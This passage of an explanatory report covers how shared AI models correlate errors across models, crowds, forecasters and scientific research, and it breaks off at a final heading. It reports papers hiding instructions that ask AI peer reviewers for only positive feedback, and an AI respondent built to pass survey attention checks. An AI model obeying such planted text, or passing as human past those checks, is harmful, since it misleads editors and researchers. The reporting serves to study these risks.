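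Training on each other's output can make individual models more accurate while making their errors more correlated. For example, if two models estimate a quantity with independent errors of variance 100, the average of their estimates has an error variance of 50. If each model then trains on an equal mixture of both models' output and learns the average, its own error variance falls to 50. But the two models now make identical errors, so averaging their answers still gives a variance of 50. Someone who consults one model gets a more accurate answer than before, but someone who consults both gains nothing from the second and no longer sees the disagreement that might have warned them of an error.

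*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) uses the term "knowledge collapse" for a continuing narrowing of ideas. As its title states, differences between models mitigate this collapse. Developers therefore have a reason not to train on a pool of everyone's output, although the calculation shows why each of them might gain by doing so.

Models can also pass on traits that don't appear in the text. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes an experiment on "subliminal learning" in which researchers gave a model a preference for owls and had it produce data unrelated to owls. A second model trained on that data picked up the preference, even after the researchers had filtered the data. This happened only when both models came from the same base model. Hidden errors would therefore spread this way among closely related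 models, while a false date stated in the text can pass between any two.

### Filtering and checking synthetic data

Developers can try to remove synthetic text from their training data, or keep only the synthetic text that passes a check.

Removing synthetic text requires telling it apart from human text. Some developers could add watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that mark a text as machine-made, but this would not help with text from models without them. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) instead scores a whole collection of documents by its variety of words, its share of rare phrases, and how much the predictability of each text varies across several small models. Legal, medical and computer texts are naturally repetitive and can look synthetic. A simple threshold produced a false alarm rate four times the target, and a better statistical method brought it close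 to the target.

In a small training test, the synthetic text caused no measurable loss of accuracy, so the test could not show whether removing it helps. Removing more text than was synthetic, however, risked doing harm. A filter that discards unusual human writing could cause the loss of rare knowledge it was meant to prevent.

Developers who can't identify synthetic documents may still know when they collected each batch. Amin and colleagues show that when contamination is heavy, giving extra weight to the earliest data produces a more accurate estimate than weighting all batches equally.

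Checking aims to remove errors from synthetic text, and how well it works depends on whether the checker makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the text. Suppose a model's answers are right 80% of the time, and a checker accepts 95% of the right answers. If it also accepts 10% of the wrong ones, only 2.6% of the accepted answers are wrong. A checker that resembles the model might accept 60% of the wrong answers, and then 13.6% of the accepted answers are wrong.

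Both filters improve the data, but the errors that get through are the ones the model and the checker share. The next model therefore learns from data with fewer errors, but a larger share of them are errors that similar models would also miss. Checking works best in programming and mathematics, because a computer that runs a program or verifies a formal proof doesn't share a language model's mistakes. Checking a date in local history is much harder, because the checker may have learned from the same ten web pages as the model.

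### Evidence from deployed models

Developers now routinely train models on synthetic data. They use models to generate practice problems and reword web pages, and they train small models to imitate larger ones. Their new models have kept getting better, which is strong evidence against the most dramatic version of model collapse, in which a few generations of training on synthetic data make models useless.

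Test results for new models are weaker evidence about rare knowledge, because the tests mostly cover skills and facts that many people care about. A model can improve on all of them while losing facts about the history of a small town. New models are also often larger or train on more data, which helps them learn rare facts and could hide a loss caused by synthetic text. Researchers could test for this loss directly by asking successive models from one developer about obscure facts, chosen by how rarely they appear in writing from before 2022, and separating the effect of synthetic data from the effects of size and training. The experiments described above instead use small models, simplified tasks or a single round of training.

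Synthetic data may also cause some of the errors that models from different companies share, but outsiders can't separate its effect from those of other possible causes.

Continued progress is little evidence of whether this second harm is occurring. In the example of the two models that trained on each other's output, both became more accurate at the same time as their errors became identical.

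## People who consult the same AI models

People can come to share errors, much as models do when they train on each other's output. If colleagues who used to judge separately all start by asking the same AI assistant, each may improve while their remaining errors become more alike. Their combined judgment could then get better or worse. Researchers had studied an older version of this question by letting people see one another's answers.

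### Seeing other people's estimates

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006. Each student answered every question five times, alone in a cubicle, and earned money for estimates close to the truth. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average, all 12 members' estimates or, in the control condition, nothing.

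Many students got the order of magnitude wrong, so a few huge guesses dominated the ordinary mean. Switzerland had 184 inhabitants per square kilometre, but the mean of the first estimates was 2,644. Lorenz and colleagues therefore judged the crowd by its geometric mean, in which a guess ten times too high cancels one ten times too low. The geometric mean for this question was 132.

Seeing other people's estimates made the students' answers much more alike, but it did not significantly reduce the group's error. The truth also tended to fall nearer the edge of the group's range of estimates, or outside it, while the students became more confident.

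Some of that confidence was justified. The diversity prediction theorem implies that if diversity falls and the crowd's squared error stays the same, the average individual error must fall too. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) reports that a reanalysis of the Zurich data confirmed that it did. The typical student had learned something from the others. The person most at risk of being misled was an outsider who mistook 12 similar answers for 12 independent confirmations.

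Becker also describes a larger experiment, run with colleagues, in which the group itself became more accurate. Its 1,360 participants estimated quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar or the calories in a plate of food. Some worked alone. The others were placed in networks of 40, where they saw the average estimate of the people they were connected to and then revised their own estimate twice. In decentralised networks everyone had the same number of connections, while in centralised ones one randomly chosen person had far more connections than anyone else.

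In the decentralised networks, the spread of the estimates fell by 43%, the average individual error by 23%, and the error of the group's mean by 10%. People who revised their estimates without seeing anyone else's improved by only 3%, and their group means did not significantly improve.

The group mean improved because people who started out more accurate changed their estimates less. Suppose the true number is 100 and two people guess 110 and 160, for a mean of 135. After seeing each other's guesses, the first person moves a fifth of the way towards the second, to 120, and the second moves three-fifths of the way towards the first, to 130. The guesses are now 10 apart instead of 50, and their mean has improved to 125. If both people had moved by the same amount, the mean would have stayed at 135.

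In the centralised networks, the result depended on the central person's first estimate. When it pulled the group's mean towards the truth, the mean's error fell by 43%, and when it pulled the mean away from the truth, the error rose by 19%. Across all trials, the error did not change reliably.

Becker argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement of the size seen in decentralised networks. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) gives another reason for the conflicting results. It reanalyses four experiments with 2,885 participants, including both of these, and finds that the best network depends on the first estimates. If the estimates roughly follow a bell curve, equal influence works better. If a few estimates are enormous, giving one person more influence tends to help, because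 a randomly chosen person probably didn't make one of them.

In the Zurich data, for example, the ordinary mean was closer to the truth than a student's own first estimate in only 21% of cases, so moving it towards one random student's estimate would often have helped. The choice of average therefore affects whether social influence appears to help or harm, because the geometric mean that Lorenz and colleagues used had already removed most of the error caused by huge guesses.

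These experiments concern numerical estimates. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) simulates votes on yes-or-no questions. Voters repeatedly copy or oppose people they meet, except for a few leaders who never change their minds. Networks dominated by a few well-connected voters produced more correlated votes and less accurate majorities than networks where people mostly met their neighbours.

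### One adviser for everybody

An AI model with many users resembles the person in the middle of Becker's centralised network, except that it can reach far more people and need not revise its answer after hearing theirs. If everyone gives weight $w$ to the model's estimate $A$ and the remaining weight to their own, the crowd's mean changes from $\bar{x}$ to

$$wA + (1-w)\bar{x} .$$

Almaatouq and colleagues use a formula of the same form, with the central person's estimate in place of the model's.

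People can give AI advice a lot of weight. In a forecasting experiment with 69 participants, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) estimated weights of 0.65 and 0.55 for two kinds of AI adviser and 0.55 for a human expert. The sample was small, and the plausible range for each of these estimates runs from about 0.4 to 0.7 or more. When participants saw advice from both AIs, they gave their own first forecast a weight of only 0.35. People may trust human experts just as much, but they usually ask different experts, whereas millions may ask the same model.

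Suppose people's estimates of an ox's weight have independent errors with a standard deviation of 60 pounds and no shared bias. A model's errors have a standard deviation of 20 pounds, and everyone gives its estimate a weight of 0.6. A person's typical error then falls from 60 pounds to about 27. For a crowd of $n$ people, the expected squared error of the mean changes from $3{,}600/n$ to

$$\frac{0.4^2\times 3{,}600}{n} + 0.6^2\times 400 = \frac{576}{n} + 144 .$$

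The two are equal when $n$ is 21. The advice makes the mean more accurate for smaller crowds and less accurate for larger ones. With 10 people, the typical error of the mean falls from 19 pounds to 14, but with 100 people it doubles from 6 to 12. Adding more people cannot remove the last term, which comes from the model's error.

Large crowds lose less accuracy by consulting the same model if their members already share errors. If people's errors had a correlation of just 0.05, the typical error of an unlimited crowd would be 13.4 pounds without advice and 13.1 with it. This assumes the model's errors are unrelated to the crowd's. A model that had learned the crowd's misconceptions would be less useful.

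### When advice helps each person but hurts the majority

Majority votes show the same conflict. In the table, an AI model is right on 90% of questions, and each person adopts its answer 60% of the time and otherwise judges alone. People in the first crowd judge independently when they don't use the model, and each is then right 70% of the time. The second crowd is the one from the jury theorems, for which 80% of questions are easy and the rest are hard. Without the model, its members are right 70% of the time on easy questions and 30% of the time on hard ones. The model is equally accurate on both kinds.

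| People voting | Independent crowd, no advice | Independent crowd, with advice | Easy and hard questions, no advice | Easy and hard questions, with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 82% | 62% | 79% |
| 3 | 78% | 88% | 67% | 85% |
| 9 | 90% | 91% | 74% | 89% |
| 25 | 98% | 90% | 79% | 90% |
| 101 | 100% | 90% | 80% | 90% |

Advice from the model makes the individuals in both crowds more accurate. Among 25 independent people, however, it lowers the majority's accuracy from 98% to 90%, because the majority now fails almost every time the model does. In the second crowd, advice also makes the majority more accurate, because the unaided majority was wrong on the hard questions and the model gets most of those right.

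In a large crowd, advice changes the majority's answer to a question only if it moves the share of correct votes across 50%. It makes the majority more accurate overall if it corrects more of the majority's answers than it makes wrong.

If people follow the AI's advice so often that the group can't overrule it, as in the opinion-leader model, a large group's majority vote is as accurate as the AI. The advice then improves the vote only if the AI is more accurate than the unaided majority. An AI that is more accurate than a typical person but less accurate than the unaided majority makes individuals more accurate and the majority less accurate.

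People can avoid this result by following good advice more often than bad. If more than half of them are right when the AI is wrong, a large group deciding by majority can benefit from the AI without repeating its mistakes.

### Experiments with AI advice

*How large language models can reshape collective intelligence* (Burton, Lopez-Lopez and co-authors, 2024) argues that language models can both improve and damage people's ability to solve problems together. Experiments on AI advice support both possibilities, although some of the clearest experiments used other kinds of AI.

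*Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured errors directly. The researchers taught 336 medical trainees at a Chinese hospital to diagnose lung cancer, then had each trainee classify 30 scans as benign or malignant. The trainees had help from an AI system during training, diagnosis, both or neither. The system, which was not a language model, classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly. The researchers then combined the answers of every possible committee of three trainees.

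| AI help | One trainee | Majority of three | Expected majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| Training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| Diagnosis only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

AI help during diagnosis made both individuals and committees more accurate, and it brought committee accuracy closer to what independent errors would have produced. Committees of trainees who had help during both training and diagnosis were more accurate than the AI itself, which was right on 83.3% of the scans. Help during training alone also made committees more accurate, but it slightly widened their gap from the independent case, perhaps because the trainees had all learned the same things.

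He and colleagues also counted, for each scan a trainee misread, how many others in the same condition had misread it. The number fell from 47 without AI to 26 with AI during diagnosis. Part of that drop occurs because people who make fewer errors have fewer to share. Dividing by the overall error rate roughly removes this effect. Without AI, a scan that one trainee misread was about 1.8 times as likely as an average scan to be misread by another, compared with about 1.3 times with AI during diagnosis.

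Trainees who had AI only during diagnosis gave the right answer on 77% of the scans that the system classified correctly and on 67% of those that it got wrong. Because they were right more than half the time even when the system was wrong, a majority vote could often correct its mistakes. The trainees could see the scans for themselves and could win a prize for accuracy, so they had both the means and a reason to disagree with the system. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject may have neither. Small groups like these committees of three also gain most easily from advice, so the result doesn't show what would happen in a large crowd.

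In a second experiment with 240 trainees, some lost their AI help halfway through. On the remaining 15 scans, these trainees were right 88% of the time, compared with 78% for trainees who had never had help, and their committees were right 93% of the time, compared with 82%. They had learned from the AI without all starting to make the same mistakes.

*Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2021) found the opposite for groups. AI advice made individuals more accurate, but it also made their choices more alike, and they lost much of the knowledge they had that the AI lacked. In simulations based on the experimental data, groups with AI advice were far less effective than groups without it. Personalising the advice helped both individuals and groups. This study also bears on errors, and it fits the case in which a crowd can no longer correct its adviser.

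AI advice can also lead people to answer when they would otherwise have abstained. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which automatically displayed AI advice reduced "I don't know" responses by 33 percentage points. The share of correct answers fell by 20 points, or by 13 when more was at stake. The drop in accuracy depends on how good the advice was, so those figures can't be applied to AI assistants in general.

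A crowd can still become less accurate when fewer people abstain. Suppose 40 people out of 100 have an opinion on a question, and 32 of them are right. If the other 60 say they don't know, the majority is right by 32 to 8. If half of those 60 instead adopt a wrong answer from the same AI, the majority is wrong by 38 to 32.

### Forecasters before and after ChatGPT

Individual forecasters also seem to benefit from AI. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a preregistered study in which an AI assistant improved people's forecasts even when its instructions made it overconfident. But that result doesn't show whether a crowd of such forecasters would improve too.

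*The Oracle's Fingerprint* tested whether the crowd's forecasts on the forecasting site Metaculus moved towards those of language models after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It used 179 questions that were open both before and after the release. The crowd's forecasts did move towards the models', but they also moved towards the eventual outcomes, as forecasts should when new information arrives. After allowing for this, a gap of 10 percentage points between the crowd and the models was associated with a movement of about 0.2 points towards the models, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

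The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Its "after" measurement was the first forecast recorded from February 2023 onwards, when people had barely had time to change their habits. The site also reports a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, so a few people copying a chatbot would hardly move it. Even if there was no effect then, that would be little evidence about forecasters in 2026.

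In the same study, the crowd's forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.084 on the full set of questions, compared with 0.161 for the best of three models. A forecaster who was less accurate than that model could improve by copying it, but if everyone did, the crowd's forecast would get worse. These were older models, however, and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* reports that groups of models can now approach the accuracy of human crowds. As that gap closes, a crowd would lose less accuracy by following them.

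Before ChatGPT's release, the crowd and the models tended to overestimate or underestimate the same kinds of events, with a correlation of 0.87. This correlation is based on only five categories of question, so it may be due to chance. If it isn't, the models may have learned some of their biases from people, and their advice would reinforce mistakes the crowd already made. After the release, the correlation was −0.28, which is equally weak evidence that the crowd had become less like the models.

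### Writing and opinions

Studies of AI writing help usually measure how similar people's texts are, not whether they contain the same errors. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser reported in 2024 that people who received story ideas from a language model wrote stories that readers rated more highly, but the content of the stories as a whole was more alike. This finding shows a loss of variety among ideas rather than a rise in error correlation.

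Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing*, had 379 people write either an argumentative essay or a story. They could write alone or with ChatGPT. In one version of the experiment ChatGPT only polished their text, and in another it wrote the first draft. The finished texts were less varied when ChatGPT wrote the first draft. This study, too, measured the writing rather than mistaken beliefs, and similar essays don't necessarily share factual errors.

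The study's design accounts for some of the similarity. There were only three essay topics and three story prompts, and ChatGPT received the same instruction for everyone who used it on a given topic or prompt. Users who phrase their own requests might get more varied drafts. Participants also chose whether to use ChatGPT after seeing how much each option paid, and those who chose it may have differed from those who didn't.

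People who started from an AI draft were also less willing to take responsibility for problems such as misinformation in the finished text. If they also check the text less carefully, the same false claim could survive in many essays, but nobody has shown that this happened in the experiment.

AI writing assistants can also affect what people believe. Li and colleagues cite research in which assistants that favoured one side of an issue changed the opinions people expressed and, subtly, the opinions they held. Growing more alike in their values doesn't necessarily make people more wrong, but on questions of fact, a widely used assistant could shift its users' beliefs in the same direction. Many later conversations between those users would then seem to confirm what the assistant had suggested.

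### Asking people first

The order in which people and AI give their answers can protect some independence. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared the usual arrangement, in which a person sees an AI's recommendation and accepts or rejects it, with one in which the person and the AI judge separately. If the two disagree, a second person breaks the tie. The separate judgments produced more accurate decisions in every dataset, because people who saw the advice first could not tell well enough when it was wrong. (Groups that combine human and AI judgments in other ways belong with the methods for handling dependence.)

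Someone brought in to break a tie is useful only if they have not already asked the same AI. An organisation can arrange this by recording everyone's answer before anyone sees the AI's advice. This also preserves disagreements that people would otherwise have settled by adopting the AI's answer.

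## AI-assisted research

Science has long relied on independent checks. One laboratory reports a result, a second laboratory that had no part in the work repeats the experiment, and reviewers judge the papers separately. The second laboratory's agreement counts as confirmation because it would probably have found something different if the first had been wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence if both teams used the same AI model to choose a method, summarise earlier work and analyse their data, even though their papers still appear independent.

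Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they thought it saved them almost seven hours a week.

Shared tools caused shared errors before AI. Microsoft Excel used to turn some gene names into dates, so that SEPT2 became 2 September. In 2016, Mark Ziemann and colleagues reported that about a fifth of the genetics papers they checked that had Excel gene lists contained such mistakes. Researchers can use a language model at nearly every stage of a project, rather than at a single stage like a spreadsheet.

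Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, describe four roles that scientists imagine for AI. An Oracle reads the literature and suggests hypotheses, a Surrogate stands in for human participants or other sources of data, a Quant analyses data, and an Arbiter reviews papers. They warn of two monocultures, by analogy with fields planted with a single crop. In a monoculture of knowers, AI replaces people who would have brought different backgrounds and assumptions. In a monoculture of knowing, researchers favour the questions and methods that suit AI.

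Only the first of these directly removes independent sources. Narrower questions can still be answered correctly, but researchers may miss what lies outside them. Messeri and Crockett add that scientists may not notice the narrowing, because many new results can look like broad exploration. Their argument is about risks, and how far it applies depends on what happens at each stage of research.

### Choosing a question

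The largest study of topic choice mostly concerns older kinds of AI. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, searched 41.3 million natural science papers published since 1980 and identified 310,957 that used AI methods. They represented each paper's subject as a list of numbers and used these to measure the range of subjects covered by random batches of papers. The median range was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for others. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations.

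The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, not science before AI with science after it, so it doesn't show that AI has narrowed science as a whole by that amount. AI papers made up only 0.75% of all the papers. Scientists who publish more may also cover more topics overall, even if their papers are closer together in subject. Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully establish cause and effect and that their results for the years since ChatGPT are preliminary, though they point the same way.

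The clustering seems to come from the availability of data. AI papers concentrated on subjects with plenty of data, while a subject's popularity, earlier impact and funding priority made almost no difference. If many teams study one subject because it has a convenient dataset, a fault in that dataset can mislead all of them.

Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper. Citing one another less may reduce copying among these papers, but they can all inherit a mistake from the paper they build on, and their authors are less likely to hear from a colleague who has found it.

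Language models can affect the choice of question more directly, because scientists ask them for ideas. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists often asked ChatGPT to suggest topics when exploring possible directions, but when working on a specific question they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked for criticism or refinement. According to OpenAI's announcement of the study, 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. All 1,819 had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so the share among all scientists may be lower.

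AI models don't seem to steer researchers toward the same few topics. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers that the same research communities published in 2026. As a group, the proposals cited work as diverse as the papers did and took up similar tasks and methods, but they rarely included the specific approaches that researchers went on to use. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated them below the human papers, most of all on expected success.

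Models that propose ideas easily leave scientists with more ideas than they can test. In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, about 41% of scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. It would help if models could also choose which ideas are worth testing.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) compared how AI models and researchers judge proposals for AI safety research. Researchers individually scored AI-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimate that another researcher would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researcher 60% of the time, and most other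 models did about as well as chance.

Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models in November 2026 (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*). Two scored near 50% and one scored lower. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the test can't rank the models or show that newer ones are worse. The best model scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, so part of its difficulty was in comparing answers to the same question.

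The 77% measures agreement among the researchers, not whether the proposals they chose would have led to better research. But discussion did not raise agreement merely by making people conform. When Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's choices with those of two others who had held a separate discussion, agreement among strongly confident choices still rose from 53% before discussion to 68% afterwards.

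If nine independent judges each chose correctly 60% of the time, their majority would be correct 73% of the time, almost as often as two researchers agree with each other. A panel of nine models would probably be correct much less often than that, because models' errors are strongly correlated on other tasks.

Models do better when they can learn from results. In *TasteVal* (2026), models were given a fixed problem and feedback from experiments, and the best model exceeded the expert baseline. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar division in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

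### Reading the literature

Reading and writing account for more than half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT, according to Liao and colleagues. Two teams that read the same flawed summary of earlier work may start from the same mistake, even if they later collect their own data.

One such mistake is to overstate how broadly a finding applies. For example, a drug may have helped 60 patients in a trial at one hospital, but a summary may include only the claim that the drug helps patients. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases, even when instructed to be accurate. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as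 in summaries by people.

Because these errors tend in one direction, reading summaries from several models would not average them away. The exact rates are for models that newer ones have replaced, but a reader can test any model by checking whether its summary keeps the limits stated in the original paper.

Models can also direct researchers to the same sources. Algaba and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, had GPT-4o suggest references for 10,000 papers. Its 274,951 suggestions favoured papers that were already highly cited. Famous papers often deserve their fame, but a researcher checking whether a famous result is wrong needs the obscure paper that failed to replicate it.

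### Labelling and analysing data

Social scientists often use language models to label texts, for instance to mark which of 100,000 posts are angry. A labeller can be mostly accurate and still create a false result. Suppose a study compares 1,000 posts from each of two towns, and 300 of each town's posts are actually angry. The model labels the first town's posts perfectly but mistakes the second town's dialect for anger in 100 calm posts. It labels 95% of all the posts correctly, yet the study finds that 40% of posts in the second town are angry, against 30% in the first. This false difference would be statistically significant on a standard test.

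Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often model labels lead to wrong conclusions. They had 18 models repeat 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies, collected 13 million labels, and tested 2,361 hypotheses. The labels led to wrong conclusions for about a third of the hypotheses with the best models and about half with small ones. An unscrupulous researcher could make almost any hypothesis look statistically significant by trying a few models and several wordings of the instructions.

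A shared labeller also weakens replication. Suppose two laboratories test the same false hypotheses on separate data, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. Both will wrongly confirm a given hypothesis only 0.25% of the time. If both use the same labeller, and its bias creates the expected effect for 10% of the hypotheses, that rate rises to about 10.2%. Once the first laboratory has reported a false positive, the second has about a 70% chance of repeating it, up from 5%.

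Researchers also disagree about how to analyse data that they all accept. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams to use the same football records to test whether referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not, a disagreement that readers of a single team's paper would not have seen.

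AI analysts also disagree. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) had AI agents with different models and instructions test fixed hypotheses on three datasets. Their estimates varied widely, and some analyses supported a hypothesis that others rejected. Changing the model, or the outlook it was instructed to adopt, shifted the results even among analyses that passed a check for sound methods.

*Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (2026) gave the same stock market data to 150 agents running on two versions of Claude. The agents differed considerably in how they measured the same thing, such as counting trading volume in dollars or in shares. Each version had its own consistent preferences, so the 150 analyses were far from independent. Written criticism from other AI agents hardly changed the spread of the estimates. After the agents saw highly rated example papers, the spread fell by 80 to 99%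 among those that settled on the same kind of measure, apparently because they imitated the examples.

These results suggest that AI analysts will not always agree. Their disagreement is useful because it shows which conclusions depend on debatable choices. But a range of answers from one model reflects only the choices that model tends to make. Agreement is even weaker evidence when the agents have read the same example, as it was for people who saw one another's estimates.

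### Survey respondents

A survey can lose its independent sources when researchers replace people with simulated respondents, or when human respondents ask a model to answer for them.

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues had ChatGPT answer questions from a long-running American election survey while posing as people with given characteristics. Its answers were close to the real ones on average but varied less. When the researchers used the answers to estimate how opinions depend on characteristics such as age or party, 48% of the estimates differed significantly from those based on people's answers. In about a third of those cases, the relationship went in the opposite direction.

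When an AI model simulates survey respondents, adding more of them makes the survey look more precise but doesn't reduce the model's bias. The usual margin of error falls from about 3 percentage points with 1,000 respondents to about 0.3 with 100,000.

Human respondents can also introduce correlated errors without the researcher knowing, by using language models to write their survey answers. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero, 2025) found that about a third of participants recruited through the research platform Prolific said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions. Model-written answers were more alike and more positive than answers people had written before ChatGPT. Because the figure may include people who use a model only in some surveys, it doesn't show that models write a third of all answers.

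Automated respondents are harder to exclude than careless people. Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, the questions researchers use to catch people who aren't reading. This shows that such respondents can get through, but it doesn't measure how many already do. Researchers who interview people in person or recruit them from a list of known addresses have evidence that doesn't depend on those checks.

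### Peer review

Journals and conferences usually ask several reviewers to judge a paper separately, so that one can catch what another misses. In 2025, Pangram Labs, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, examined 75,800 reviews submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference. Its software classified about 21% of them as entirely AI-written and found signs of AI use in more than half, *Nature* reported in *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI*.

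At that rate, a paper with four reviews has about a 20% chance of receiving at least two that are entirely AI-written, if such reviews are spread at random. An author or editor would see two reviewers making the same objection and might give it extra weight. The detector can't identify cases where a reviewer formed an opinion first and only asked a model to write it up, so some of these reviews may still contain a separate human judgment.

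AI help can also push reviews in one direction. *The AI Review Lottery* (Latona, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) estimated that reviewers used AI for at least 15.8% of reviews at the 2024 ICLR conference. When an AI-assisted review and another review gave the same paper different scores, the AI-assisted review gave the higher score 53.4% of the time. For papers near the acceptance threshold, an AI-assisted review raised the chance of acceptance by an estimated 4.9 percentage points.

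Some authors have tried to exploit the models' shared weaknesses. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 research papers with hidden instructions to AI reviewers, such as a request to give only positive feedback. People could not see the text, but a model given the file would read it, so one hidden sentence could influence every reviewer who relied on a vulnerable model.

Models can help reviewers without replacing their judgments. At ICLR 2025, organisers randomly selected more than 20,000 completed reviews to receive AI feedback. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar et al., 2025) reports that 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews. The model pointed out vague comments and possible misunderstandings, and the reviewers decided what to change. This arrangement keeps the reviewer's first opinion, but advice from one model could still make thousands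 of reviews more alike.

### Proofs and experiments as outside checks

Similar AI models can all miss the same mistake in a proof, even when many of them review it. A proof checker can catch such mistakes. In the programming language Lean, a mathematician or model writes the theorem and every step of its proof as computer code, and a program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from earlier ones under fixed logical rules. If a step doesn't follow, the kernel rejects the proof, even if the argument sounds plausible and every model accepts it. The kernel could contain a bug, but it is small enough for people to examine closely, and programmers have written separate versions that can check the same proofs.

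A flawed proof has almost no chance of passing, so by the likelihood rule a pass is very strong evidence.

This difference mattered in practice on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. The company withdrew three of them over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check (Xena Project, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, November 2026), which left about 400 without it.

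A proof checker easily catches sign errors, because a step that needs a minus sign doesn't follow from one with a plus. Three withdrawals out of 722 manuscripts do not give an error rate, since nobody could read them all carefully in a day. For manuscripts without checkable code, readers still have to follow the argument or write a formal version.

Even a perfect proof checker can't establish that a formal statement matches what its author meant. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone forgets to require that the second number be prime, the statement becomes trivial, because 2 is prime and every such number is 2 plus another number. Lean will accept the easy proof, and a careless reader may think the conjecture has been proved.

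Some of Lean's conventions can cause subtler mistakes. It defines 2 − 3 as 0 for non-negative whole numbers, and it defines division by zero as 0. These conventions are harmless to someone who allows for them, but they can change the meaning of a formula copied from a textbook. Contradictory assumptions are another danger, because any statement can be proved from them.

A mathematician therefore has to read the statement and its definitions. This is usually much less work than checking the proof, because a statement may take a few lines and its proof hundreds of pages. If a model wrote the statement and definitions, similar models asked to check them may make the same mistakes. The proof checker also doesn't establish that the result is new or important, or that the English manuscript matches the code.

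Laboratory measurements can provide a similar outside check. If ten models predict that a molecule will bind to a protein, they may all have learned from the same faulty database entry. A test-tube measurement doesn't depend on that entry. Contamination or a faulty instrument can still make the measurement wrong, but those causes are unrelated to the error in the database.

Measurements made in the same way can share errors. In September 2011, the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos sent from Geneva to a detector in Italy had apparently arrived about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. The team repeated the experiment with shorter pulses and got nearly the same result. They later traced it mainly to a badly connected fibre-optic cable, which had affected both runs. A separate detector, ICARUS, found no sign of faster-than-light travel. A second answer from the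 same AI model can likewise repeat the first one's error, which a separate check like ICARUS could reveal.

An experiment also gives direct evidence only about what it measures. For example, a molecule that binds to a protein may not cure the disease. If an AI model interprets the result, the model's errors can again affect the conclusion.

These checks are harder to speed up than the production of ideas. Codreanu and colleagues found that as AI makes computational work faster, the bottleneck moves to physical experiments and validation. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating the coming wave of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. In fields such as history, where nobody can rerun an event, the nearest equivalent to a new experiment is often a record that the original researchers and their models had not seen.

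### Whether AI widens inquiry

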